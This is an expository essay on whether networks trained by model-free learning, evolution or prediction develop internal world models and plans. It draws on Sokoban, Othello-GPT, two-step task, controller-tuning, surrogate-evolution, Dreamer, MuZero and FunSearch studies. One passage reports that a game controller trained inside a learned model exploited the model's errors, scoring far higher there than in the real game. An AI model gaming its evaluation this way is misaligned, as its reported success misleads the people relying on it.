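In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design to test, in three steps, whether it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them.

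Bush and colleagues first looked for the parts of a plan. For every square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the next box to leave it would go. Either answer could be "never". The answers depend on the agent's future moves, which the board does not show directly. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the network's 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation. This first step showed that the plan was recoverable from the activations, but the network might not have been using it.

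Next, they tracked how the plan formed. Together, the answers for all the squares trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several routes often grew at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and then a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later moves increasingly well. This improvement is an average over 1,000 episodes, but the evidence that the network evaluates routes comes from selected examples.

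The third step was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

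| Layer edited | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore uses the plan. Snapshots from early in training also support this conclusion, because the agent began to benefit from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

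### From a plan to a planning algorithm

A network can have a plan without having compared it with any other. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues drew this distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and found much better evidence for plans than for comparison. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. On hard levels, editing the predicted direction of a box changed its actual direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they counted any alternative direction that didn't lead to an obvious dead end. But they found no sign that the network assigned each plan a value, and concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search through alternatives.

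The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent made the same moves afterward for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles seem to give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

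In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high activation generally means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

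The network builds a route in several stages. Suppose a box has to go four squares to the right:

1. The network marks the first square of a route at the box and the last one at the target.
2. Certain weights copy the activation for "right" from each square to the next one on the right. Others extend the route backward from the target. These weights encode a fact about the game, that a box pushed to the right ends up one square further right.
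3. A wall in the way produces negative activations. The same weights pass these back along the route and erase it step by step, which lets another route take over.
4. If two routes need the box to leave a square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon became inactive, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. They also strengthened the second stage's weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled a network trained on ten-by-ten boards to solve a forty-by-forty level.

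This comes close to planning in the full sense. The network predicts where pushes lead, drops routes that fail and selects one of the rest before it acts. Its evaluation is crude, though. Each step reduces the reward, but the activations don't record how long a route is. Short routes usually win because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the weights as a partial model of the game's transitions.

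The main mechanisms also appeared in four other separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban network's designers didn't give it the rules of the game, but its structure gave it some help. Moves in Sokoban depend only on nearby squares, and the network applies the same local computation at every square, so it can learn once what a push does and use that anywhere on the board. A recurrent network without this grid structure solved only 74% of levels.

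### Maps in agents that navigate and forage

A network can also learn a map with much less help from its design. Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. The agents sensed only their own movement, and their networks used standard parts with no built-in grid. They still reached the goal about 95% of the time, partly by following walls, and used memories up to about 1,000 steps old.

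The researchers could decode a rough map of the building from an agent's memory. When they gave that memory to a second agent, it found shortcuts that the first had not taken, so the memory contained spatial information that another agent could use. This does not show that the first agent used the map to choose its route. To show that, one would have to edit the map and see the agent go the wrong way as a result. Exploratory detours tended to drop out of memory, as one would expect if training preserved only what helped the agent reach its goal.

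*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (NeurIPS 2025) studies recurrent networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning in a larger world with food patches and predators. It analyses the agents' behaviour and internal activity together, much as biologists study animals, and reports structured, "planning-like" behaviour without a separate memory module or world model. This extends the finding beyond puzzles and buildings, but planning-like behaviour is weaker evidence than the edited routes in Sokoban.

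### The two-step task

Psychologists often have only behaviour to go on, so they designed an experiment in which choices alone should reveal whether someone is using a model. In the two-step task, a subject chooses between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 usually leads to state S1 and A2 to state S2, but sometimes each leads to the other state. Each state then gives a reward with a certain probability. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version, in which the usual transition happens 70% of the time, each state offers a second choice, and the reward probabilities drift slowly.

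The informative case is a reward after an unusual transition. Suppose a subject chooses A1, lands in S2 by chance and is rewarded. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A1, because A1 came before the reward. A model-based learner concludes that S2 is a good place to be and switches to A2, which usually leads there. Altogether there are four cases:

| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
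|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeats the action | Repeats the action |
| Unusual transition, reward | Repeats the action | Switches |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats the action |

These are tendencies, not certainties, so researchers compare how often a subject repeats an action in each case.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network a version of this task. The usual transition had a probability of 75%. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state had the higher rate changed at random between episodes. Always choosing the better action would therefore earn a reward on 70% of trials, and always choosing the worse one on 30%. On each trial the network received its previous action and reward as well as the current state. A model-free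 algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many episodes.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) developed this work in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. After they froze the trained network's weights, it could still learn within an episode which state was giving rewards, but only through changes in its activity. They call this meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process produced a network that carries out another. In a related task, they estimated the network's learning rate from its choices and found it was orders of magnitude higher than the training algorithm's rate of 0.00005.

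In the two-step task, the network's choices followed the model-based pattern in eight separate training runs. Its reward prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it expected and those it got, also followed this pattern. In the one network whose errors Wang and colleagues analysed, a model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation, while a model-free algorithm's accounted for almost none. They suggest that the brain may work similarly, with dopamine training the prefrontal cortex by a model-free method and the cortex then learning in a model-based way. If so, disrupting dopamine signals during early training should prevent animals from developing model-based behaviour.

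### How a habit can look like a plan

The choices don't settle what the network was doing, though. Imagine a subject with this note taped to the table:

- Reward in S1: choose A1.
- Reward in S2: choose A2.
- No reward in S1: choose A2.
- No reward in S2: choose A1.

Following the note gives exactly the model-based column of the table, though the subject never has to predict where an action will lead. For example, if the subject chooses A1, makes an unusual transition to S2 and is rewarded there, the subject then switches to A2.

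Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a model-free learner can learn which action to choose by treating the last trial's state and outcome as a cue. They also simulated a "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running estimate of which state is currently rewarding and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. On a simplified version of the task, both earned more reward than ordinary model-free learners, so training for reward can favor these strategies.

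Changing the task can make an ordinary model-free learner look model-based. In the simplified version, one state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. When a learner picks the better action, a usual transition tends to bring a reward and an unusual one tends not to. Trials with a usual transition and a reward, or an unusual transition and no reward, therefore include many on which the learner already strongly preferred the better action, and it is likely to repeat that action whatever the outcome. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known statistical correction removes this effect, but the correction doesn't expose the subject with the note.

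Wang and colleagues acknowledged the objection in 2016. Their later analysis looked at the effect of several earlier trials. This is evidence against a note that depends only on the last trial, but not against the latent-state agent, because its estimate also builds up over several trials.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the task and compared their choices with the model-based and latent-state accounts. Algorithms of both kinds fitted best overall, but only the latent-state algorithm matched the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial. With more training, the networks moved closer to the latent-state solution. Such a network tracks which state is currently rewarded, but it may have no model of the transitions, only a rule such as "if S2 is rewarded, choose A2". Training could produce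 that rule because the transitions never changed.

One remedy is to change the transitions during the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses them, so that A1 usually leads to S2. Following the note then leads to bad choices until the subject rewrites it, whereas a model-based learner can update its model and work out the new best action. This remedy works only if the subject isn't told when a reversal happens. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trained an artificial agent on a task with changing transitions, but gave it an input that indicated which transitions were in force, so a note with eight lines instead of four would be enough for that agent.

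### Evolved networks

The evidence is thinner for artificial evolution. In an early example, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996), a genetic algorithm evolved the weights of a recurrent network that controlled a small robot with a limited battery. The fitness score rewarded the robot for moving fast and staying away from walls, but not for reaching the charging area. The robot still evolved to return there before its battery ran out. Activity inside the network varied with the robot's position, like a rough map. The robot's route depended on its position and remaining charge, so the network probably used this map, but the evidence is mainly a correlation between activity and position.

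Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* how a model could arise without any training to predict. Evolution motivated the question, since it selects animals for survival and not for accurate forecasts. Their agents often couldn't see the real environment. At those moments a second network, whose only purpose was to help the agent earn reward, supplied a substitute observation. This network came to predict the environment well enough to be useful. However, only the content of the model emerged. The designers had built in the division of labour between model and policy by setting aside a network for the missing observations and making the agent depend on it.

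Animals remain the best evidence that evolution can produce creatures with models. But a rat learns the map of a particular field during its own life, much as the network with frozen weights learns within an episode which state currently gives reward.

### A board inside a network that predicts moves

The best-known example comes from supervised gradient descent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next move. It never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules. After training on 20 million random games, it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the network did almost as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had removed from its training data.

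A small nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to flip a piece on this internal board, and the predicted moves changed to those legal on the edited board. Measured against those legal moves, the predictions averaged about 0.1 errors with the edit and about 2.7 without it. The method worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game.

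Simple linear probes did badly at first, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, whereas the earlier probes had tested whether it was black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked well, and simple edits to the internal board changed the network's predictions to match, which shows that the network uses the board to predict moves. This isn't evidence of planning, because predicting random legal moves doesn't require looking ahead.

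Later work varies what the network has to predict. In *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (2026), a network receives a movement and predicts which object it will find at the new position. It learns to add up its movements and to associate objects with places, and it can learn the layout of a new scene without any change to its weights. This training task is already close to learning a world model, because the network must predict what an action will bring into view, but the designers did not specify how it should do so.

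In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained recurrent networks to make sense of noisy input, but not to predict it. They then froze the weights and trained a linear readout to predict what would come next. At moderate levels of noise, the readout did better than a linear model trained separately for prediction. This makes sense because expecting a certain word makes it easier to hear on a bad phone line. The readout alone shows only that predictive information can be recovered from the networks. Gupta and Tabas also found that the networks respond to each input in proportion to how far it departs from what was predicted, and they conclude that the networks rely on prediction.

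### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict very well and still have an inaccurate model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed possible turns and usually found valid routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and some that passed over other streets.

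If two journeys have reached the same junction and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be open to both. If they have reached different junctions, some continuation should be possible for one but not the other. The taxi networks often failed tests of these two conditions. Checking one turn at a time misses such failures, because a network can get most turns right with very little knowledge. In Connect Four on an extremely tall board, for instance, every column is legal for most of the game, so a program that ignored the board would almost never propose an illegal move.

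Because of the faults in the map, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds when unexpected detours affected 1% of the turns. A network trained on random drives through the city handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. Efficient routes use a limited set of streets, so training on them does little to make a network learn the rest. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

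These results are consistent with the recovery theorems, which assume a general competence that a network lacks if it fails after a small detour. But the results do limit what we can conclude from a successful probe. A probe may find the right junction on most ordinary journeys even though the network treats two routes to that junction as if they ended in different places.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces between the bodies. A network that had discovered Newton's law of gravity should have been able to predict the forces after this training, but this one predicted them poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions were not Newton's and differed from one sample to another. The network had learned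 to continue orbits without learning a law that it could apply to a new task.

In the same study, networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This isn't an error in the original task. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that predicting the next step doesn't always require knowing the state of the world. If someone wanders at random over an endless grid, their position doesn't help predict their next step, but it helps a lot if they have to be home after ten steps. The paper varies such constraints on walkers while keeping the grid fixed, which separates the structure of the world from what the task needs. It suggests that a network's earlier layers may extract useful facts, including the state of the world, and its later layers turn them into a prediction. A probe in the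 middle of a network could then find a better map than the network's answers reveal, but training favors keeping only the parts of the map that improve those answers.

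## Searches that use a model and products that contain none

The Sokoban network learned to plan even though its training algorithm had no model of the game. Engineers routinely get the opposite result when they run a search that builds a model to decide what to try next, but produces a design that contains no model.

### Tuning the gains of a controller

A grinding machine has a motor that moves the grinding wheel along an axis, and a controller that sets how hard the motor pushes. Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a controller of this kind. Its main part is two formulas:

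target speed = Kp · (position error)  
force = Kv · [speed error + (1/Ti) · accumulated speed error]

The three numbers Kp, Kv and Ti, loosely called gains, determine how the axis behaves. If they are too high or too low, the axis overshoots, vibrates or lags. To score a set of gains, one runs the machine through a working cycle and measures the errors. Every trial takes machine time, so the search should use as few trials as possible.

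Bayesian optimization saves trials by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the cost of untried gains and how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar gains have similar costs. Suppose that before any trial the model expects a cost of 12 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 4, and that the first trial costs 6. For other gains, whose cost has an assumed correlation ρ with the cost of the first ones, the prediction becomes

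mean = 12 + ρ · (6 − 12)  
standard deviation = 4 · √(1 − ρ²)

An acquisition rule then picks the next trial. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best cost so far, where a trial that doesn't beat it counts as zero.

| Candidate gains | ρ | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the first | 0.99 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
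| Fairly similar | 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| Very different | 0.1 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The search tries the fairly similar gains because, although their predicted cost is higher than 6, the prediction is uncertain enough that the actual cost may well be lower. It then adds the result to its data, updates the model and repeats the process.

Khosravi and colleagues also used a second Gaussian process to predict overshoot and multiplied the expected improvement by the probability that the overshoot would stay within a safe limit. If the fairly similar gains had only a 30% chance of being safe, their value would drop to 0.14, and the search would stay close to the first trial.

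In simulation, the method tuned all three numbers with 25 initial trials and 40 to 100 more. The quantity it minimized ended at almost half the value reached by a standard automatic method, which needs only one trial. On the real machine, Khosravi and colleagues tuned Kp and Kv in 46 experiments and improved performance by more than 20%. They used 26 of those experiments to find the gains at which the axis began to vibrate and 15 to collect the model's first data, and they used the model to choose only the other five.

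The finished controller doesn't use either Gaussian process. It contains the formulas and their numbers, and someone inspecting it couldn't tell whether a statistical model or an experienced technician had picked the numbers. The accumulated error in the second formula counts as a minimal model under the internal model principle, as it would in a cruise control. But the engineers introduced that term when they chose the formula, and the controller doesn't use it to predict anything.

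Khosravi and colleagues call their method "model-free", although it fits two models. *Performance-Driven Cascade Controller Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the same kind of tuning as modelling "the performance of a closed-loop system as a function of controller gains". The two descriptions are compatible if "model-free" means that the search has no model of the machine's dynamics. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues use the word in this sense in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), where they classify such tuning as "episodic, model-free policy search". Their tutorial tunes a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and deliberately omits the equations of motion because the search doesn't need them. Even in this sense, the tuning of the grinding machine was not entirely model-free, because Khosravi and colleagues used a simulation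 of the axis to choose the range of gains to search.

According to Stenger and colleagues, Bayesian optimization can often work with only tens of trials, where deep reinforcement learning may need millions, because engineers have already chosen a suitable type of controller and left fewer than ten numbers to tune. Bayesian optimization can tune a model-free controller that follows a fixed formula, but it can also tune a model predictive controller, which plans at every step by using a model to compare possible sequences of actions.

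### Evolution with fewer real trials

Evolutionary algorithms produce many candidates in each generation, and testing them all may take too many resources. In surrogate-assisted evolution, a learned model predicts the candidates' scores, and the search tests only the most promising ones. Stork and colleagues describe up to three layers in such a search: the real process, a simulation of it, and a surrogate. Each layer after the first takes fewer resources to run than the one before it but is less accurate.

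*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares searches for aircraft wings described by 38 numbers each. Simulating the airflow around a wing takes about 30 processor-core hours, while a trained surrogate model predicts the result in about a second. Each search could use up to 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations. Simulating 4,096 wings would have taken about 125,000 core-hours, compared with about 1,000 for 32.

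The score was the ratio of lift to drag. At medium load, the best evolutionary search with a surrogate recommended a wing with a valid score in all ten runs, and the average ratio was 33.0. Bayesian optimization without the surrogate did so in seven runs, and the average was 17.0. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate, because the two searches used different algorithms and the first also started with the results of 62 earlier simulations.

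A surrogate can also mislead the search. The wing surrogate had learned only from simulations that worked, and it often gave high scores to wings whose simulations failed. One version of CMA-ES (the evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its mutations) completed its search using the surrogate, then simulated the 32 best wings it had found. It recommended a valid wing in only four of ten runs at medium load and in none at low load. Another version simulated one wing after every eight generations and used the result to change its later proposals. It recommended a valid wing in all ten runs at medium load and in six at low load.

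*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (Habtemariam and Lee, 2026) used real tests in a similar way to correct a surrogate's errors while searching for the parameters of two economic simulations. In each round, the surrogate ranked every candidate, the simulation tested the top half, and the surrogate learned from the results. The best combinations of methods cut computing time by 32% on one simulation and 61% on the other, but no surrogate significantly improved accuracy.

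A less accurate surrogate is sometimes more useful. Nishihara, Jin and Nakata (2026), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models*, tested only one new candidate per generation and averaged several small neural networks that differed in how they balanced accuracy against simplicity. On problems with 30 or 50 parameters, networks chosen for accuracy alone gave better results over the first few hundred trials, but by the thousandth they more often gave worse ones. Simpler surrogates tend to smooth away small dips in the landscape, much as wide mutations do in an evolution strategy.

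The simulations used to train a surrogate also have to be counted. *Multi-Label Classification with Constrained Search for Inverse Design* (2026) describes a method that designs an antenna for a requested frequency with only 10 full simulations. A conventional search used 200 and still had a larger median frequency error, 35 MHz against 23 MHz, though its antennas had much deeper resonances. Generating the training data for the faster method took 31,659 simulations. The method saves 190 simulations per request, so it takes about 167 requests to make up for them.

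Some searches can't test new candidates and must rely on a surrogate fitted to old data, which *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) calls the offline case. In every case, the engineers keep the surrogate and can study it to learn which design variables matter, but a wing built from the 38 numbers would contain no model of the air.

### Policies trained in a learned simulator

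Bayesian optimization reduces a whole trial to one score. A trial also provides observations at every moment, which a search can use to learn how the environment behaves.

PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, does this with the same kind of statistical model, but its Gaussian processes predict how the state will change after an action rather than how much a set of gains will cost. In one experiment, a motorised cart had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. PILCO tried a policy on the real cart, recorded the motion and fitted the model. It then used the model to calculate how likely various future states were under the policy, and the expected cost. By differentiating this calculation, it found how to change each policy parameter to lower the cost. Once it had improved the policy using only the model, it tried the new policy on the cart and repeated the process.

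PILCO learned the task from 17.5 seconds of experience on the real cart. The finished policy was a formula, with about 300 parameters, that turned the current state into a force. This formula could control the cart after the model had been deleted. Stenger and colleagues caution that such methods depend heavily on how well the learned model matches the true dynamics.

Model-based policy optimization, which Janner and colleagues presented in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), applies a similar idea to neural networks. Errors in a learned model build up over long simulations, so the method simulates only short sequences, each starting from a state the agent has visited. An ordinary model-free algorithm then trains the policy on the simulated experience. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as the model-free algorithm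 alone did after 3 million.

Both routes produce the same type of policy network, which acts without the simulator. But a large network may have formed a model of its own, as the Sokoban network did, so deleting the simulator doesn't prove that the network contains no model.

### What remains when the agent acts

Other systems keep part of the model they were trained with. Ha and Schmidhuber built agents for a car-racing game and a shooting game in their 2018 paper *World Models*. Dreamer, by Hafner and colleagues, learns many tasks by practising in a learned model. AlphaZero plays board games using their exact rules, while its successor MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns a model of each game.

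| Agent | What it uses to choose an action | What it can do without after training | Does it search ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's driver | Image encoder, memory of a predictive network, linear controller | The output that predicts the next image code | No |
| Dreamer | Encoder, recurrent memory, actor | Predictors of future states and rewards, image decoder, critic | No |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Rules of the game, policy and value network | Nothing | Yes |
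| AlphaZero without tree search | Policy network | Simulation of future positions, value estimates | No |
| MuZero | Encoder, learned dynamics, policy and value network | Nothing | Yes |

Ha and Schmidhuber's driver first compresses each image of the track to 32 numbers. A recurrent network, trained to predict the next compressed image, adds 256 numbers of memory. The controller has 867 parameters and multiplies these 288 inputs by fixed weights to get the steering, acceleration and braking. CMA-ES found the parameters by testing candidate values in the real game. The average score was 906 with the network's memory and 632 without it. The driver therefore benefits from what the network learned by predicting, although it never simulates possible futures.

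For the shooting game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model, so the search used the model too. The controller sometimes exploited errors in the model. When the model's predictions had very little randomness, one controller scored 2,086 in the model and only 193 in the real game. More randomness made the errors harder to exploit, and the scores were then 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

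Dreamer also trains inside its model. Starting from a situation in its past experience, it simulates about 15 steps and uses the predicted rewards to train two networks, a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses actions. In the real environment, the agent updates its recurrent memory with each observation and its own last action, and the actor uses the result to choose the next action. The agent would act the same way without the components that predict future states and rewards, but it still needs the encoder and memory, which are also part of the world model.

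AlphaZero can run with or without its explicit model. With the model, it runs a tree search, using its network to choose which branches to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. Without the search, it plays the move that the network rates highest. DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and 3,055 for its network alone. By the standard Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

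The network may still do some look-ahead without the tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. On selected puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations linked to that future move also affected the network's choice of current move.

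MuZero searches through a tree as AlphaZero does, but the positions in its tree are lists of numbers that its networks produce. One network turns the current observation into such a list. A second takes a list and a possible action and produces a reward and the next list. A third estimates the value of a list and suggests actions. Training unrolls this process for five steps and corrects the predicted rewards, values and policies, but never requires the lists to reproduce the board or screen.

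The model therefore only has to be accurate about what affects those predictions. If the colour of the background has no effect on the game, MuZero can ignore it, and it can treat two different positions alike if they call for the same moves and lead to the same rewards. This is the value equivalence described in the section on recovering models. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He et al., 2024) found that the model became less reliable at judging policies that differed from those MuZero had followed while collecting its data. MuZero plans with its model at every move, but the model might be of little use to someone who wanted an accurate description of the game.

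### When a language model writes the mutations

The surrogates in wing design evaluate candidates that another process has generated. A learned model can also generate them. *Evolutionary Generative Optimization* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces mutation and crossover (the recombination of two parents) with a network that learns to turn worse candidates into better ones. The network trains on every pairing of a worse candidate with a better one, so 90 worse and 10 better candidates give 900 examples without new trials.

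That network learns only from the current search, while a large language model starts with what it has learned from a vast amount of text and computer code. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), uses such a model to evolve programs:

1. The search picks a few earlier programs, favouring those with high scores.
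2. It shows them to the language model in order of score and asks for an improved version.
3. It runs the new program on test problems.
4. If the program works, the search stores it with its score, and may use it as a parent later.

One of FunSearch's tasks was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin with enough room. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, always chooses the fullest bin that has room. On test problems with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a program that FunSearch found used only 0.68% more.

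Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the evolved programs often avoid leaving small gaps. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 33 units left and another has 60. Best fit would choose the first bin and leave a gap of 3, which may never be filled. An evolved rule might choose the second and leave a more useful gap of 30. The program is a short function that gives each bin a score. It reflects a fact about the items, but it doesn't predict which items will arrive or compare possible futures.

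The language model chooses the next candidate, so it is a search-level model even though it need not predict a program's score, and the search is not model-free. Like an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, it makes some candidates much more likely than others, but it can also draw on programming techniques and published heuristics that never appeared in the population. Its mutations are not blind in the biologist's sense, because asking for a better program makes useful changes more likely. Only the selection step, in which FunSearch runs each program to find out how good it is, resembles natural selection.

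AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and can change whole files of code. It typically needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. One result was a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule is a few lines of arithmetic on the processing power and memory that a job needs and a machine has free. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keeps training the language model during the search, so that its proposals also reflect what has worked on the current problem.

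In the wing study by Yang and colleagues, a language model had still more freedom. Their AI agents could read earlier wing data, write programs, run their own numerical searches and query the surrogate before choosing a wing to simulate. After 32 simulations, the best wings from one type of agent averaged a lift-to-drag ratio of 33.04 at medium load, the same as the best evolutionary search that was reliable at that load. The agent's wings did better than that search's at low load, 18.23 against 16.76, and worse at high load, 30.24 against 31.64. The agents had different starting information, and the study didn't match total computing time, so these figures don't show which method is more efficient.

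Extra modelling did not always help the agents. One agent built its own predictor of wing performance, which came to overestimate performance by about 12%, while the supplied surrogate stayed within 0.5% of the simulated result. After four simulations, agents that had to write reflections on their results or compare several plans had done no better overall than agents that could work as they liked.

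## Which inferences from the search to the product fail, and which hold

A search that uses a language model to propose mutations can produce a packing rule that contains no model, while blind mutation can produce a rat that has a mental map of its surroundings. Five common arguments start from something true but still draw conclusions about the product directly from the search, or about the search from the product.

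### "Evolution uses no model, so animals are bundles of reflexes"

A remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides can seem to support this inference, though few biologists would state it so bluntly. They wrote in 1992 that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers, because natural selection can't tailor an animal's behaviour to the specific situation it is in. The online post *Optimisation* goes further and claims that selection creates things that generalise poorly. Its examples include people who use contraceptives and people who eat so much ice cream that they get heart problems.

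Tooby and Cosmides are right that selection is absent at the moment of action. Something else, such as a reflex, a habit or a planner, has to fit the animal's behaviour to the situation, and all of these are adaptations. Gwern Branwen quotes the remark in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* and contrasts evolution, which designed the human brain but plays no role at "runtime", with the brain, which can plan for events decades away.

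The contraceptive example shows only that the old connection between a person's desires and the number of their children fails when contraception is available. The person's model of reproduction still generalises very well. Someone who takes the pill predicts that sex can lead to pregnancy and prevents it with a drug that none of their ancestors encountered.

*Optimisation* grants that every predictive optimizer emerged from a selective one. A commenter on the post suggests that this happens when conditions vary a great deal from place to place, because the easiest thing for selection to produce may then be a predictor that makes the local adjustments. We can infer from selection's blindness only that selection doesn't make those adjustments, not how the animal makes them.

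### "Animals can plan, so evolution must have planned"

A rat's ability to plan a route shows only that planning helped earlier rats. Nothing had to anticipate the maze this rat is in. Even an evolved bias in development, which can make useful variants more common, reflects only what worked in the past. Some people who accept evolution still attribute foresight to it. Their mistake is similar to that of the watchmaker argument, which *Optimisation* lists among its examples and which holds that living things are too complex to have arisen without an intelligent designer.

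The post also describes a political version. People notice that a system seems well set up to work against them and infer that somebody designed it that way. They may be right that it is well set up to work against them but wrong that somebody designed it to.

Selection isn't automatically the right explanation either. Branwen points out that it needs entities that vary, replicate and succeed or fail. Companies vary and go bankrupt, but they can't copy themselves as bacteria can, and a spin-off may have none of its parent's strengths. Branwen thinks this explains why the average company seems little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, apart from new technology. One has to study the process to find out whether foresight, selection or something else produced a good design, because the design's quality alone doesn't show which.

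### "The agent learned without a model, so it can't plan or adapt"

In one online exchange, a participant described a model-free policy as a large collection of rules, each linking a kind of input to a behaviour that past reinforcement has favoured. Another cited a standard laboratory test in which a model-based learner can change its behaviour after a single reward, while a model-free learner needs many episodes to undo what it has learned.

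Both descriptions fit an agent that stores its values in a table, but not every agent that a model-free algorithm can produce. The Sokoban network forms a plan before it moves, and the network in the two-step task went on learning after the researchers had frozen its weights. The training algorithm determines how the weights change, but it doesn't specify what a network with memory computes between those changes. The network's behaviour can therefore adapt quickly even if its weights change slowly or not at all.

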